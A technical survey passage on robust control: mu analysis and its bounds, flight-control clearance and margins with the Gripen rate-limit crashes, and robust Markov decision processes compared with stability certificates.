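d²x/dt² + 0.02 dx/dt + (1 + δ)x = 0

If δ is real, the weight comes to rest whenever δ is above -1, so the stiffness can fall by almost 100%. But the complex value δ = -0.02j cancels the damping at the resonance, so complex mu is about 50 and the complex test guarantees stability only for errors below about 2%.

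Mixed mu allows real and complex blocks together. Its upper bound has a second matrix of unknowns, G, with nonzero entries only for the real blocks:

M*XM + j(GM - M*G) - β²X ≤ 0

For a single real parameter with X = 1, the condition is |M|² - 2g·Im(M) ≤ β², where Im(M) is the imaginary part of M. If Im(M) is nonzero, some g makes the left side negative, and the bound drops to zero. This is correct, since a real δ cannot satisfy 1 - Mδ = 0 when M isn't real.

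In the spring example, M(jω) is real only at zero frequency. Mixed mu is 1 there and 0 at every other frequency. A logarithmic frequency grid never includes zero, so someone using one would conclude that no change in stiffness can cause instability. Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991), in *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*, describe a related problem, in which a tiny change in the model can make real mu jump. They review a remedy that adds a little complex uncertainty to each real parameter. With a complex part 1% as large as the real one, mu in the spring example becomes a continuous function of frequency that peaks at about 1.2, near 0.4 radians per second.

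Narrow peaks also occur in larger models. *Worst Case Analysis of a Simple MIMO Mass-Spring-Damper System* (Halton, Hayes and Iordanov, 2005) analyses two masses connected by springs and dampers, with uncertainties of 50% in the masses, 40% in the springs and 30% in the dampers. A sweep over 300 frequencies gave an upper bound that peaked at 0.921, which appeared to prove stability. A denser sweep between 0.8 and 1 radian per second found a peak of 1.132 near 0.86.

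Halton and colleagues conclude that the system is not robustly stable, but an upper bound on mu above 1 does not prove this. Masses joined by springs and dampers lose energy as long as all the constants are positive, so the system is stable for every value in the set. The first constant to reach zero is a mass, which does so at twice the stated uncertainty, so the true peak of mu is 0.5. The example shows that a grid can miss the peak of the upper bound and that the bound can be more than twice the true value.

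ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, warns that using a frequency grid that misses the critical frequency overestimates the margin. Its mu software avoids this by finding scalings at one frequency, then using the eigenvalues of a matrix to compute the interval over which they remain valid. It repeats this until the intervals cover the frequency range. Halton and colleagues instead treat frequency as one more real unknown, which turns the sweep over an interval into a single skewed mu problem.

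### NP-hardness and branch and bound

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of real parameters grows. Young and colleagues cite a result by Jiri Rohn and Svatopluk Poljak that a special case with only real parameters is NP-complete, and add that the general mixed problem is just as hard. In 1994, Richard Braatz and colleagues published a proof that the real and mixed problems are NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for either could be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

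This NP-hardness result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The NP-hardness proof translates known hard problems into mu problems, and the translation is valid however fast 3-SAT can be solved. A polynomial-time algorithm for mixed mu would still prove P = NP, which remains an open question. The refutation affects only stronger claims, which assumed the hypothesis to conclude that such problems need exponential time.

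The standard way to tighten the bounds is branch and bound. The program splits the range of one real parameter in half and computes both bounds on each half. It discards pieces whose upper bound is already low enough and splits the rest again. Each split can double the work, so the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

Young and colleagues compared two versions on 100 random problems at each size, stopping any run after 1,000 steps. The first used crude, quickly computed bounds and split a randomly chosen long side. Its number of steps grew exponentially even on the easiest tenth of the problems, and many runs did not finish. The second used the best available bounds and tested every direction before each split. It solved all the problems, and its number of steps grew moderately. They add that the first version might be faster for fewer than ten parameters,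 and that even the second must take exponential time on some problems.

### Errors that change with time

A parameter may also vary while the machine runs, as an aircraft's dynamics do with speed. The plain small-gain test covers this, but the test with a different D at each frequency does not. A D that depends on frequency is a filter, and filtering a signal before multiplying it by a changing gain gives a different result from filtering it afterwards. D and Δ therefore do not commute, so the argument for the upper bound fails. The argument still holds if D is the same at all frequencies.

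The difference can be large. Take two 1×1 blocks and

M(s) = [[0, (s+10)/(s+1)], [0.25(s+1)/(s+10), 0]]

The determinant is 1 - 0.25δ₁δ₂ at every frequency, so mu is 0.5 and the loop tolerates fixed linear errors up to size 2. With a single D for all frequencies, the best bound is 1.58, which permits errors only up to size 0.63. A fixed linear block responds to a sine wave at the same frequency, so the first entry's tenfold gain at low frequencies is always paired with a correspondingly small gain in the second. A time-varying block can move the energy to a frequency where the second gain is ten times larger.

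The test with constant D is exact when the full blocks may be any time-varying linear systems. Packard and Doyle prove that it is sufficient, and credit independent work by Jeff Shamma and Alexandre Megretski for the proof that it is necessary. It is also easier to compute than mu, because it needs a single linear matrix inequality instead of a frequency sweep.

*Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ* (Doyle, Packard and Zhou, 1991) ranks the tests by strictness. Passing with constant D implies passing with a separate D at each frequency, which implies that mu is below 1, but neither implication holds in reverse. Slowly changing parameters fall between the two extremes. Integral quadratic constraints, a later generalisation of these scalings, can include a limit on how fast a parameter changes.

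### How close the bounds are in practice

ONERA tested its SMART library for mu analysis, along with other published algorithms, on 36 benchmarks from the literature. The benchmarks range from textbook examples to a flexible aircraft, a space shuttle and a launcher. The largest is a biochemical network with 13 real parameters, each repeated 39 times. Of the 36, 29 have only real parameters and the other seven include complex blocks.

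| Benchmarks | Average gap between bounds | After branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| 29 with real parameters only | 12.71% | 0.95% |
| 7 with complex blocks | 0 | not needed, except in one case |

For 19 of the 29 real problems, the two bounds matched without any branching. Branch and bound lowered the upper bound on the other ten, though it sometimes took a very large amount of computation. The lower bounds were therefore nearly exact, and most of the original gap came from the upper bounds, which made the certificates understate the true margin.

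The power iteration worked well on problems with complex blocks but often failed on purely real ones, especially near the peaks of mu. The best method for real problems first adds a little complex uncertainty so that the power iteration converges. It then changes the real parameters in small steps until a pole of the loop reaches the stability boundary. The frequency can vary during this search, so a fine frequency grid is unnecessary. The method took less than a second on average for 28 of the problems and 47 seconds for the biochemical network.

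These results are encouraging, but they cover only 36 published benchmarks, and the gap could still be large on a new problem. The software reports both bounds, so the engineer can see the gap in each case.

### Probabilities instead of the worst case

Mu gives the same weight to every plant in the set, however unlikely. Suppose the actuator and sensor errors in the small loop are constant and lie within ±35%. The limit for simultaneous errors is 29%, so the loop is not robustly stable. But if the two errors are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, the chance that they destabilise the loop is only 1.4%.

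Probabilistic mu analysis gives guaranteed limits on the probability of failure. The engineer assigns a probability distribution to each parameter, and branch and bound divides the parameter space into boxes. The upper bound on mu proves that the system is stable everywhere in some boxes, and a similar test proves that it is unstable everywhere in others. The total probability of the unstable boxes is the lower limit, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives the upper limit. Splitting the undecided boxes into smaller ones narrows the gap between the limits.

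Random simulation can estimate the same probability, but it needs many runs when failures are rare, and its limits hold only with some statistical confidence. The limits from probabilistic mu are certain for the assumed distribution. That distribution is often harder to justify than a range, because a manufacturer may know a part's tolerance but not how the errors are spread within it.

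## Robust control in aircraft and other machines, and what its certificates leave out (1987 to today)

The Space Shuttle glided back from orbit, flying S-turns under automatic control to lose speed. Its aerodynamics were poorly known just below the speed of sound, so it was a natural test for mu. At Honeywell, Doyle, Lenz and Packard (1986) analysed the controller for the Shuttle's sideways motion at Mach 0.9 and designed a new one in *Design Examples Using μ-Synthesis*. The new design was a study and did not fly, but by 1995 an H-infinity controller had flown on a Harrier jump jet.

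### The Space Shuttle study

Nine coefficients describe the forces and torques that sideslip, aileron and rudder angles produce. Near the speed of sound, theory, computation and wind tunnels all predict these coefficients badly, and there was little flight data. Honeywell's engineers had mostly searched for problems by trying combinations of coefficients that had caused them before. The structured singular value, mu, replaces this search with one calculation that covers the whole range of errors.

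Doyle and his co-authors scaled the performance weights so that the existing control law scored 0.5 on the nominal model. A peak of mu below 1 would then mean that performance became at most twice as bad anywhere in the uncertainty set.

The existing law performed very well on the nominal model. An H-infinity controller designed for that model alone did only slightly better, and tiny errors in the coefficients destabilised it. The assumed errors could also destabilise the existing law, since its mu exceeded 1 even in the stability test. The mu-synthesis design remained stable over the whole set of assumed errors, but its nominal performance was slightly worse and it just missed the robust performance target. Another design, for errors a quarter as large, slightly outperformed the existing law on the nominal model and was only a little less robust than the design for the full errors.

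The finding about the existing control law comes from a test that treats the coefficients as complex numbers, though a search over real values gave a comparable figure. For their time simulations, the engineers chose a real-valued combination of errors that left the existing law close to sustained oscillation. Several of those errors are 12% larger than the assumed limits, so that case alone does not show a failure within those limits. The model also left out the vehicle's flexibility and all nonlinearities, and Doyle and colleagues warned against drawing serious conclusions about the Shuttle from a brief study.

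### The Harrier and other applications

According to *Flight Control Systems*, a book on practical design, there was at first a "huge gap" between H-infinity theory and a control law that an aircraft could use. The controllers had many states, and engineers were unsure how to adjust them as the flight condition changed (gain scheduling). A Cambridge University research programme set out to narrow the gap, first on a generic model of a vertical-landing aircraft and then on a research Harrier.

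Hyde and Glover (1993), in *Taking H control into flight*, used loop shaping to design a control law for the Harrier's longitudinal motion (pitch, height and forward speed) and tested it with pilots in a simulator. Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995), in *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, report that the later flight tests succeeded, and expect the method to shorten design time and improve robustness for plants with several inputs and outputs.

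Much of the work on the Harrier controller went into problems the theorem does not cover. Hyde (2006), in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier*, recalls that the first version switched between controllers as the flight condition changed, and the switching points were evident in piloted simulation despite techniques meant to hide them. The team solved this by rewriting the controller as a state estimator with feedback gains, which is easier to schedule. The onboard computer was also too slow to update the controller at a rate well above the loop's bandwidth, so they used a discrete-time version of the theory.

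In a simulation study of a typical transport aeroplane, Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel designed a lateral autopilot and found that most of the effort went into formulating the synthesis model, including its weights. Engineers have also applied loop shaping to a steerable marine radar tracker and reported that it needed no retuning between installations.

Designers sometimes use H-infinity software without certifying robustness over a whole uncertainty set. For Europe's next-generation civil tiltrotor demonstrator, the designers ran a structured H-infinity optimisation on nominal models only, with gain and phase margins as constraints. They then checked how the controller performed in hover close to the ground, where the airflow differs from that in the models.

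### Margin requirements

Regulators commonly state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024, *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*). The 1970s US military specification for flight control systems requires the familiar 6 decibels and 45 degrees only in a middle band of frequencies. It requires less below that band and more above it, where models are less accurate.

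For civil transport aircraft, the US rule on aeroelastic stability covers vibrations that the airflow or the control system can feed energy into. The FAA's guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), gives numerical margins for the structural modes, the frequencies at which the airframe bends and twists. An applicant may propose other criteria with a technical justification. The European regulator, EASA (2026), describes its rule as harmonised with the US one. For rockets, NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) sets out current best practice.

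| Source | What the margin applies to | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military specification | Motions slower than 0.06 hertz | 4.5 dB | 30° |
| US military specification | From 0.06 hertz to the first structural mode | 6 dB | 45° |
| US military specification | Structural modes | 8 dB | 60° |
| FAA | Structural modes, civil transports | 6 dB | 60° |
| NASA | Rocket as a rigid body, nominal model | 6 dB | 30° |
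| NASA | Rocket as a rigid body, with parameters varied | 3 dB | 20° |

The aircraft figures apply at normal operating speeds. Both documents allow the margins to shrink to zero at a speed 15% beyond a design limit. Both also require margins for variations in only one feedback loop at a time, and the FAA asks for the gain margin and the phase margin "separately". These figures leave out simultaneous changes in gain and phase, which a disk margin covers.

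The engineers behind the military specification chose the numbers from the range that earlier successful aircraft had used, rather than deriving them from a theorem. They considered these values the minimum for largely trouble-free service.

### How engineers clear a flight-control law

Before a new aircraft flies, its manufacturer has to show the authorities that the control laws work. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding et al., 2004) describes how European industry does this. Engineers first analyse the laws on desktop computers. Pilots then fly them in a simulator, and a ground rig runs them on real hardware. The formal clearance uses all of these results.

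The main task is to find the region of speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) in which the aircraft is safe to fly. At each point, engineers linearise the full model and plot the loop's gain against its phase, and the curve has to stay out of a zone around the critical point. They repeat this for different loads of fuel and weapons and for errors in the aerodynamic data, looking for the worst combination. They change a single actuator loop in one test and several together in another, as a drop in hydraulic pressure would.

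The boundary of the zone again comes from practical experience, and a small violation need not restrict the aircraft if further study shows it is harmless. A slow instability can also be acceptable, because a pilot can correct it.

Nonlinear simulation follows. For one benchmark fighter, the tests included pulling the stick fully back, once over three seconds and once almost instantly. The angle of attack had to stay below 29 degrees and the load below seven times the force of gravity (7 g). Engineers also check for actuators that reach their limits and oscillations that persist. Flight tests come last. If the analysis fails a criterion, the aircraft can be restricted to certain flight conditions.

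Checking even just the extreme values of each uncertain parameter takes a lot of computation. Ten parameters have 1,024 combinations of extremes at every flight condition, and the worst case may lie between them. Mu analysis can clear a whole continuous region in one test. In a European project that finished in 2002, ten flight-control specialists from industry assessed mu and four other new methods on the benchmark fighter. They valued mu's ability to clear a whole region but found the method conservative and unsuited to nonlinear time-domain criteria. Converting the nonlinear model into the form required for mu analysis also took a large share of the effort.

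The specialists recommended mu for the end of the design or the start of clearance. They considered it more promising to search directly for the worst case by numerical optimisation, which works on any criterion engineers can calculate but is not guaranteed to find it. Selier and colleagues stress that manufacturers could already clear control laws successfully without the new methods. Industry wanted less effort, or more reliable results for the same effort.

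### Rate limits and saturation

A control surface can move only so far and so fast. If a sine-wave command asks for more speed than the surface has, the surface moves at its top speed in alternating directions, tracing a triangle wave that is smaller than the command and lags behind it. Let r be the command's peak rate divided by the surface's maximum rate. For r above about 1.9, the surface never catches up for more than an instant, and the main sine component of its motion has a lag of

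arccos(π/(2r))

and an amplitude of 4/(πr) times that of the command. At r = 2 the lag is 38 degrees and the amplitude is 64% of the command's. At r = 2.2 the lag reaches 45 degrees.

That equals the whole phase margin of a typical unstable fighter. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, write that the control system of such an aircraft, for example the JAS 39 Gripen, typically provides 45 degrees. They warn that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces the stability margins. The limiter also reduces the signal's amplitude, which is harmful because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum loop gain.

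Better linear margins can make this problem worse, as the small plant dx/dt = x + u shows. Suppose the actuator can change its force by at most 1 unit per second and starts from zero when a disturbance moves the state away from its resting point. With u = -2x, the loop recovers from offsets of up to about 0.71. From an offset of 0.75, the actuator builds up so much force that the state passes through zero and diverges on the other side. Raising the controller gain from 2 to 11 improves the phase margin from 60 to 85 degrees but reduces the largest recoverable offset to about 0.14.

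A pilot adds another feedback loop. When the aircraft responds late, the pilot tends to push harder, which drives the control surfaces further into rate limiting and adds more lag. Engineers call the result pilot-induced oscillation. Organisers of a workshop for AGARD, NATO's research body, wrote that the power and responsiveness of modern control systems make aircraft susceptible to delays, rate limits and saturation.

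### The Gripen crashes

Two Saab Gripens crashed this way, a prototype in 1989 and another aircraft during an air show in Stockholm in August 1993. According to Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash*, the second aircraft was finishing a full turn at 154 knots and 900 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft did not respond properly to the pilot's correction. It rolled, pitched up and stalled, and the pilot ejected.

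An inquiry board blamed a flaw in the computer system and cleared the pilot, according to an Associated Press story that Willett (1993) quoted in an online discussion that month. The story also reported that the manufacturer and military officials already knew that vigorous stick movements could put the aircraft out of control. FlightGlobal attributes both losses to extreme stick movements that saturated the control system, combined with the limited speed of the control surfaces. The delayed response then led to pilot-induced oscillations.

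A linear margin does not predict this, because it describes the loop only while the actuators follow their commands. Saab's remedy was also in the nonlinear part of the system. New software filters limited the effect of the stick as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, and removed the delay when the pilot rapidly changed the command. EASA's *CS 25.671 General* addresses a related danger by requiring large civil aeroplanes to warn the crew when the primary controls are near the limit of their authority.

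### Changing conditions and missing dynamics

Linear clearance treats each flight condition as if it lasted forever, but stability at every fixed condition does not imply stability while conditions change. For a rocket's ascent, NASA describes a sequence of linear models with constant parameters, supplemented by nonlinear simulations of the whole flight.

The weight on a spring from the mu analysis can pass every frozen test and still become unstable when its stiffness varies. With 1% of critical damping, it comes to rest for any constant stiffness above zero. But if the stiffness varies by 10% in either direction at twice the natural frequency, the oscillation doubles about every 46 seconds. Any variation above about 4% at that frequency makes the oscillation grow. Aircraft rarely vary in this way, and slow changes are usually safe, but the frozen tests do not prove that they are. Mu with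 constant scalings covers arbitrarily fast changes but is more conservative.

The uncertainty set can also leave out a physical effect. When engineers first installed a new stick-steering autopilot in a B-52 bomber, the control column began to oscillate at 4.2 hertz on the ground, and the oscillation grew until the autopilot disconnected itself. The feedback loop ran through the column and the sensor that measured the pilot's force, without involving aerodynamic forces, so an analysis limited to the aircraft's motion in flight would have missed it. The engineers changed a filter and moved the sensor.

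The model of the European benchmark fighter ignores the compressibility of air at high subsonic speeds, so a certificate for that model would not cover a real fighter at those speeds, however small its value of mu. Manufacturers of hard disk drives can define the set of model errors more reliably, because they can measure many copies of the same product.

### What field experience can show

The Harrier flights are evidence that an H-infinity controller can run on real hardware and satisfy pilots, which was in doubt around 1990. They are much weaker evidence of the certificate's value, because the certificate covers every plant in the uncertainty set and one aircraft is only one of those plants, or a narrow family of them as its fuel burns off. Similarly, a long record of safe Shuttle landings could not refute the mu analysis of the Shuttle's control law, because the vehicle had only one true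 set of coefficients and the analysis was about the worst possible coefficients.

Also, nobody flew the same Harrier with a classical control law designed with equal effort to see which law coped better with model error. Experience with margins does not settle the question either way. The X-29 flew with less than the required phase margin, and the Gripen crashes involved a type of aircraft that typically has the customary 45 degrees.

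Flight experience also gives only limited evidence of safety. If a fleet flies n hours without an accident from some cause, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such accidents is about 3/n per hour, so a million accident-free hours shows only that the rate is below about three per million hours. The FAA calls a combination of failures extremely improbable if it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by experience alone would take about three billion hours without that combination occurring.

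Long use has given the margin figures more support, and engineers have kept them because aircraft that met them mostly gave little trouble. NASA also allows a programme to consider lower margins for a particular vehicle after a successful flight and tests that confirm the model. That is sensible engineering judgement, but one successful flight is weak evidence about a rare combination of parameters.

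The public record is also incomplete. Designers publish mostly their successes, and details of failures can stay secret. The Swedish accident board's report on the JAS 39, SHK (1993), has a classified technical annex, of which only five copies existed. According to the air force magazine FV-Nytt (1994), a government commission that reviewed the project after the Stockholm crash found that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems in the years before the first crash.

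## Robust Markov decision processes: return bounds compared with stability margins (2005 to today)

Control engineers developed margins and mu for machines that should settle to a steady state. Operations researchers worked on problems such as restocking a warehouse or treating a patient over many years, where each decision changes the probabilities of what happens next and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible. They model these problems as Markov decision processes, the same model used in reinforcement learning. The probabilities usually come from limited data, so the model can be wrong. A robust Markov decision process guarantees a minimum return for every set of probabilities that is plausible given the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most of the modern theory builds on two 2005 papers, one by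 Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

### The robust Bellman equation

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a) and gives a reward r(s,a,s'). The return is the sum of these rewards, discounted by a factor γ at each step. In a robust Markov decision process, P can be any table of probabilities in an uncertainty set, such as the set of tables whose entries all lie within 0.05 of the observed frequencies. The return bound of a policy is its lowest expected return over the set, and a robustly optimal policy has the highest return bound. Researchers picture an adversary who chooses P to minimize the policy's expected return.

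For the uncertainty sets that researchers use most, the best bound solves the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over π, min over P, of Σ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γ v(s')]

Here v(s) is the best return that a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, can guarantee from s. The policy takes action a in s with probability π(a|s), and the sum runs over all actions and next states. To solve the equation, a program puts any guess for v into the right-hand side and uses the result as its next guess. Two guesses that differ by at most d in every state give results that differ by at most γd, because the guess enters only through the term γv(s'). Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ. If γ = 0.9, the error falls at least a hundredfold in 44 rounds.

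### A three-state example

Grand-Clément uses an example that resembles a machine with two buttons whose wires may be crossed. From the start state, a press takes the machine to a good state G or a bad state B, and the next step takes it back to the start. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and all other transitions give 0. Button 1 leads to G with probability p and button 2 with probability 1 - p, so p is 1 if the wiring is correct and 0 if it is crossed. With γ = 0.9, an operator who knows the wiring gets a return of γ/(1-γ²), or about 4.74.

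Now suppose p is unknown and the policy presses button 1 with probability x. The chance of reaching G is xp + (1-x)(1-p), which the adversary can reduce to the smaller of x and 1 - x. The best choice is x = 1/2. The Bellman equation for the start state becomes v = γ(1/2 + γv), which gives v = 2.37.

What a policy can guarantee depends on what the adversary may do:

| Choice open to the adversary | Best guaranteed return |
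|---|---|
| Wiring correct or crossed, fixed for ever | 4.29 |
| Any p between 0 and 1, fixed for ever | 2.37 |
| Wiring correct or crossed, chosen again before each press | 2.37 |
| Wiring correct or crossed, chosen again after seeing which button the policy presses | 0 |

Reaching the figure of 4.29 takes a policy with memory, which first presses a random button, notes whether G follows, and from then on presses the button that leads to G. If p can be any probability, the adversary can set it to 1/2, so both buttons lead to G half the time and the policy has nothing to learn. If the wiring can change between presses, what the policy learned from one press is useless for the next. An adversary who chooses after seeing which button was pressed sends every press to B.

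### Why rectangular sets are easy to solve

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can pick the transitions out of each state independently of the other states. It is (s,a)-rectangular if the choice is also independent for each action, as in the last row of the table. The sets are called rectangular because they contain every combination of allowed rows of the transition matrix, just as a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed width and an allowed height.

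Rectangularity lets us compute the worst case one state at a time. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its "action" in state s is a choice of transition probabilities. One choice of transition probabilities for all states is then the worst from every starting state, and the iteration described above finds it. For convex s-rectangular sets, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies with memory, although it may have to choose its actions at random, as in the half-and-half button press. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

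Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that this holds for general convex sets, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the NP-hard question of whether, given n cities joined by one-way roads, some round trip visits every city exactly once. Each city becomes a state with a single action, and the home city pays a reward of 1 whenever the process is there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the states are coupled because the probabilities of entering each city, like those of leaving it, must add up to 1. Under this rule, the average time between visits to the home city is at most n steps. The return is therefore at least 1/(1-γⁿ), and the adversary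 can reach that value exactly when the round trip exists, so computing the worst-case return would answer the original question.

The proof depends on the coupling rule, because without it the set is rectangular and the adversary only has to solve an ordinary decision process. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a milder coupling, a single limit on the total deviation over all states, and notes that the hard cases use many linear constraints at once.

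Rectangularity is pessimistic because uncertainty is often coupled across states. If one unknown number, such as the effectiveness of a drug, governs the transitions out of two states, a value that hurts the policy in one state may help it in the other. A rectangular set lets the number take its worst value in each state separately. The return bound still holds, but the true worst case may be much better than the bound.

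### A bounded cost on a diverging loop

Since reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, a return bound can hold for a loop that never settles. Take a plant with one state in discrete time:

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t)

Let each step cost x² + 1000u², with γ = 0.9. The state can now be any number, but the Bellman equation works as before, and cost is simply negative reward. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give the Riccati equation for such problems. With one state it reduces to

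0.9P² + 6.85P - 1000 = 0

where Px₀² is the lowest possible cost from the starting state x₀. The solution is P = 29.7, and the optimal controller is u = -0.0274x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 1.023x(t). Without noise, the state doubles about every 31 steps for ever.

The total cost is finite because the discount weight shrinks faster than the square of the state grows. The discounted cost of step t is proportional to (0.9 × 1.023²)^t, or about 0.94^t. After 100 steps the state is more than nine times its starting value, but the remaining steps contribute only 0.2% of the total cost.

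Now let the plant's coefficient a be anything from 1.04 to 1.06. The discounted cost of the same controller is

(1 + 1000 × 0.0274²)/(1 - 0.9(a - 0.0274)²) × x₀²

This cost rises with a and reaches about 43.4x₀² at a = 1.06. That value is a proven upper limit on the cost for every plant in the set, even if a changes at every step. But the closed-loop pole lies between 1.013 and 1.033, so every loop in the set is unstable. The robustly optimal controller, u = -0.0375x, lowers the worst-case cost to 40.8x₀² but also leaves every loop unstable.

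Because of the discount, the cost function V = Px² is not a Lyapunov function here, although it has the form of one. The Bellman equation gives V(now) = cost of this step + 0.9V(next), so V falls only if the step costs more than a tenth of V. Here the step costs 1.75x² and a tenth of V is 2.97x², so V rises. As de Brusse and colleagues note, a finite discounted cost certifies the stability of a different system, in which the closed-loop matrix is multiplied by √γ. For γ = 0.9, it proves only that the state grows by less than 5.4% per step.

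The example uses extreme numbers. The control penalty is large, the instability is slow, and the discount gives significant weight to only about the next ten steps. With a control weight of 1 instead of 1000, the optimal pole is 0.42, which is stable. However, de Brusse and colleagues give a two-state plant that is stable on its own but becomes unstable under the discounted optimal controller when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12.

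### The two guarantees side by side

| | Margin or mu certificate | Return bound of a robust Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The closed loop is stable, or meets a limit on a norm | The expected discounted return is at least a stated number |
| Uncertainty set | Plants within a weighted distance of the nominal model, including missing dynamics of any order | Transition probabilities between the states of the nominal model |
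| Adversary | For mu, one fixed linear error; for the small-gain test, also errors that change with time | Picks each state's transitions separately and, for stationary policies, gains nothing by changing them later |
| Horizon | Unlimited, and late behaviour counts in full | Unlimited, but with γ = 0.9 everything after 44 steps carries under 1% of the weight |
| Expectation or every trajectory | Every trajectory of the linear loop | The average over random transitions |
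| Cost of checking | A few eigenvalue problems for a norm; exact mu is NP-hard, but its upper bound is convex | A short iteration for rectangular sets; NP-hard for general ones |

A bound on expected return allows some runs to fail, even when the horizon is not a concern. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is at most 10. A lower bound of 9 on the expected return still allows one run in ten to have zero return, if the others all reach 10. A stability certificate for a linear loop covers every initial state and every admitted plant, without such exceptions.

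A stability certificate also doesn't bound the cost. The controller u = -2x stabilizes the loop for every a between 1 and 3, a far wider range than the one above. With the same costs and a = 1.05, however, its cost is about 21,300x₀², over 700 times the optimum. Robust performance partly addresses this by bounding the gain from disturbances to errors, but that gain need not match the cost that matters to the user.

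### Errors with a memory

The two kinds of uncertainty set differ most in how they treat missing dynamics. Suppose the actuator in the plant above is sluggish and delivers a force f that keeps a fraction β of its previous value:

f(t) = βf(t-1) + (1-β)u(t)  and  x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + f(t)

The controller u = -0.106x, which is optimal without discounting, stabilises the loop if the actuator is instantaneous. With the sluggish actuator, the product of the two closed-loop poles is 1.05β, so the loop is unstable when β exceeds 0.952, even though the actuator eventually delivers the full force.

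A table of transition probabilities between values of x cannot represent this actuator, because a Markov model needs the current state and action to determine the probabilities of the next state. When x is zero, the command u is zero too, but the actuator may still be pushing because of earlier commands, and the next value of x depends on how hard it pushes. The same x and u can therefore lead to different next states, depending on the earlier commands.

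A designer who knows that the actuator has one lag can add f to the state. This covers only that kind of error, whereas the block Δ in the small-gain theorem may contain any number of hidden states. The alternative is to let the adversary add any push the hidden dynamics might produce. Because that push can be large even when x and u are both near zero, the set has to allow large pushes in every state at every step, and the adversary can then keep pushing forever. The small-gain theorem avoids this problem by bounding the energy of Δ's output by the energy of its input over the whole history, so a large push is possible only after large commands. Rectangular sets can't impose such a bound because they restrict each step separately.

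### Rectangular sets and time-varying errors

Rectangularity resembles the assumption, in mu analysis, that errors may change arbitrarily fast, which allows a test with one constant scaling. Both assumptions give the adversary more freedom than a fixed unknown machine has, and both make a hard calculation easy. Grand-Clément proves a precise version for decision processes. If the adversary chooses new transitions at every step after seeing the current state, the worst return of a stationary policy equals its worst return under fixed transitions from the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original set.

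A two-state example of his shows how much this can lower the worst-case return. There is one action, and the reward is 1 whenever the state stays the same. The next state is state 1 with probability λ, regardless of the current state. If λ is fixed, the worst return with γ = 0.9 is 4.99. If λ can change at each step, the adversary makes the state alternate and the return is 0. Replacing the uncertainty set with its rectangular extension, which allows a separate λ for each state, also gives 0.

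The spring with 1% of critical damping is an example of this in control. It is stable for every constant stiffness but not for every varying one. A rectangular set over position and velocity would let the stiffness differ from state to state, so the spring could be soft while the weight moves outwards and stiff while it returns. Each half-swing would then add energy, and a stiffness variation of about 3% in either direction is enough to overcome the damping. With this set, a designer who wanted a return bound for a spring of unknown but constant stiffness would have to allow for an energy gain that no such spring can produce.

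The parallel has limits, because fixed and time-varying errors differ in mu analysis even when the blocks are already separate. The earlier two-block example tolerated fixed linear errors up to size 2 but time-varying ones only up to 0.63. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that, for a convex rectangular set, the best guaranteed discounted return is the same whether the adversary fixes its choice at the start or reacts to the whole history. Memory again explains the contrast. Frequency-dependent scalings are valid for a fixed linear block because it cannot move energy between frequencies, and a fixed row of transition probabilities has no comparable property.

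Mu analysis therefore has a practical convex test for errors known to be constant and linear. In decision theory, some intermediate uncertainty sets, called k-rectangular and r-rectangular, relax the assumption of independence between states and remain tractable, but a designer has to find one that fits the problem.

### Games and long-run averages

Both theories are based on games. The H-infinity controller plays against a disturbance, and the policy in a robust Markov decision process plays against an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of the second kind, called stochastic games, in 1953. Grand-Clément shows that an (s,a)-rectangular problem is a turn-based game in which the policy picks an action and the adversary then picks the transition probabilities. In both theories the solution is a function of the state that satisfies a one-step equation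 with a maximum and a minimum. The H-infinity disturbance can be arbitrarily large but is penalized for its energy, while the adversary in a decision process faces no penalty but must stay inside its uncertainty set at every step.

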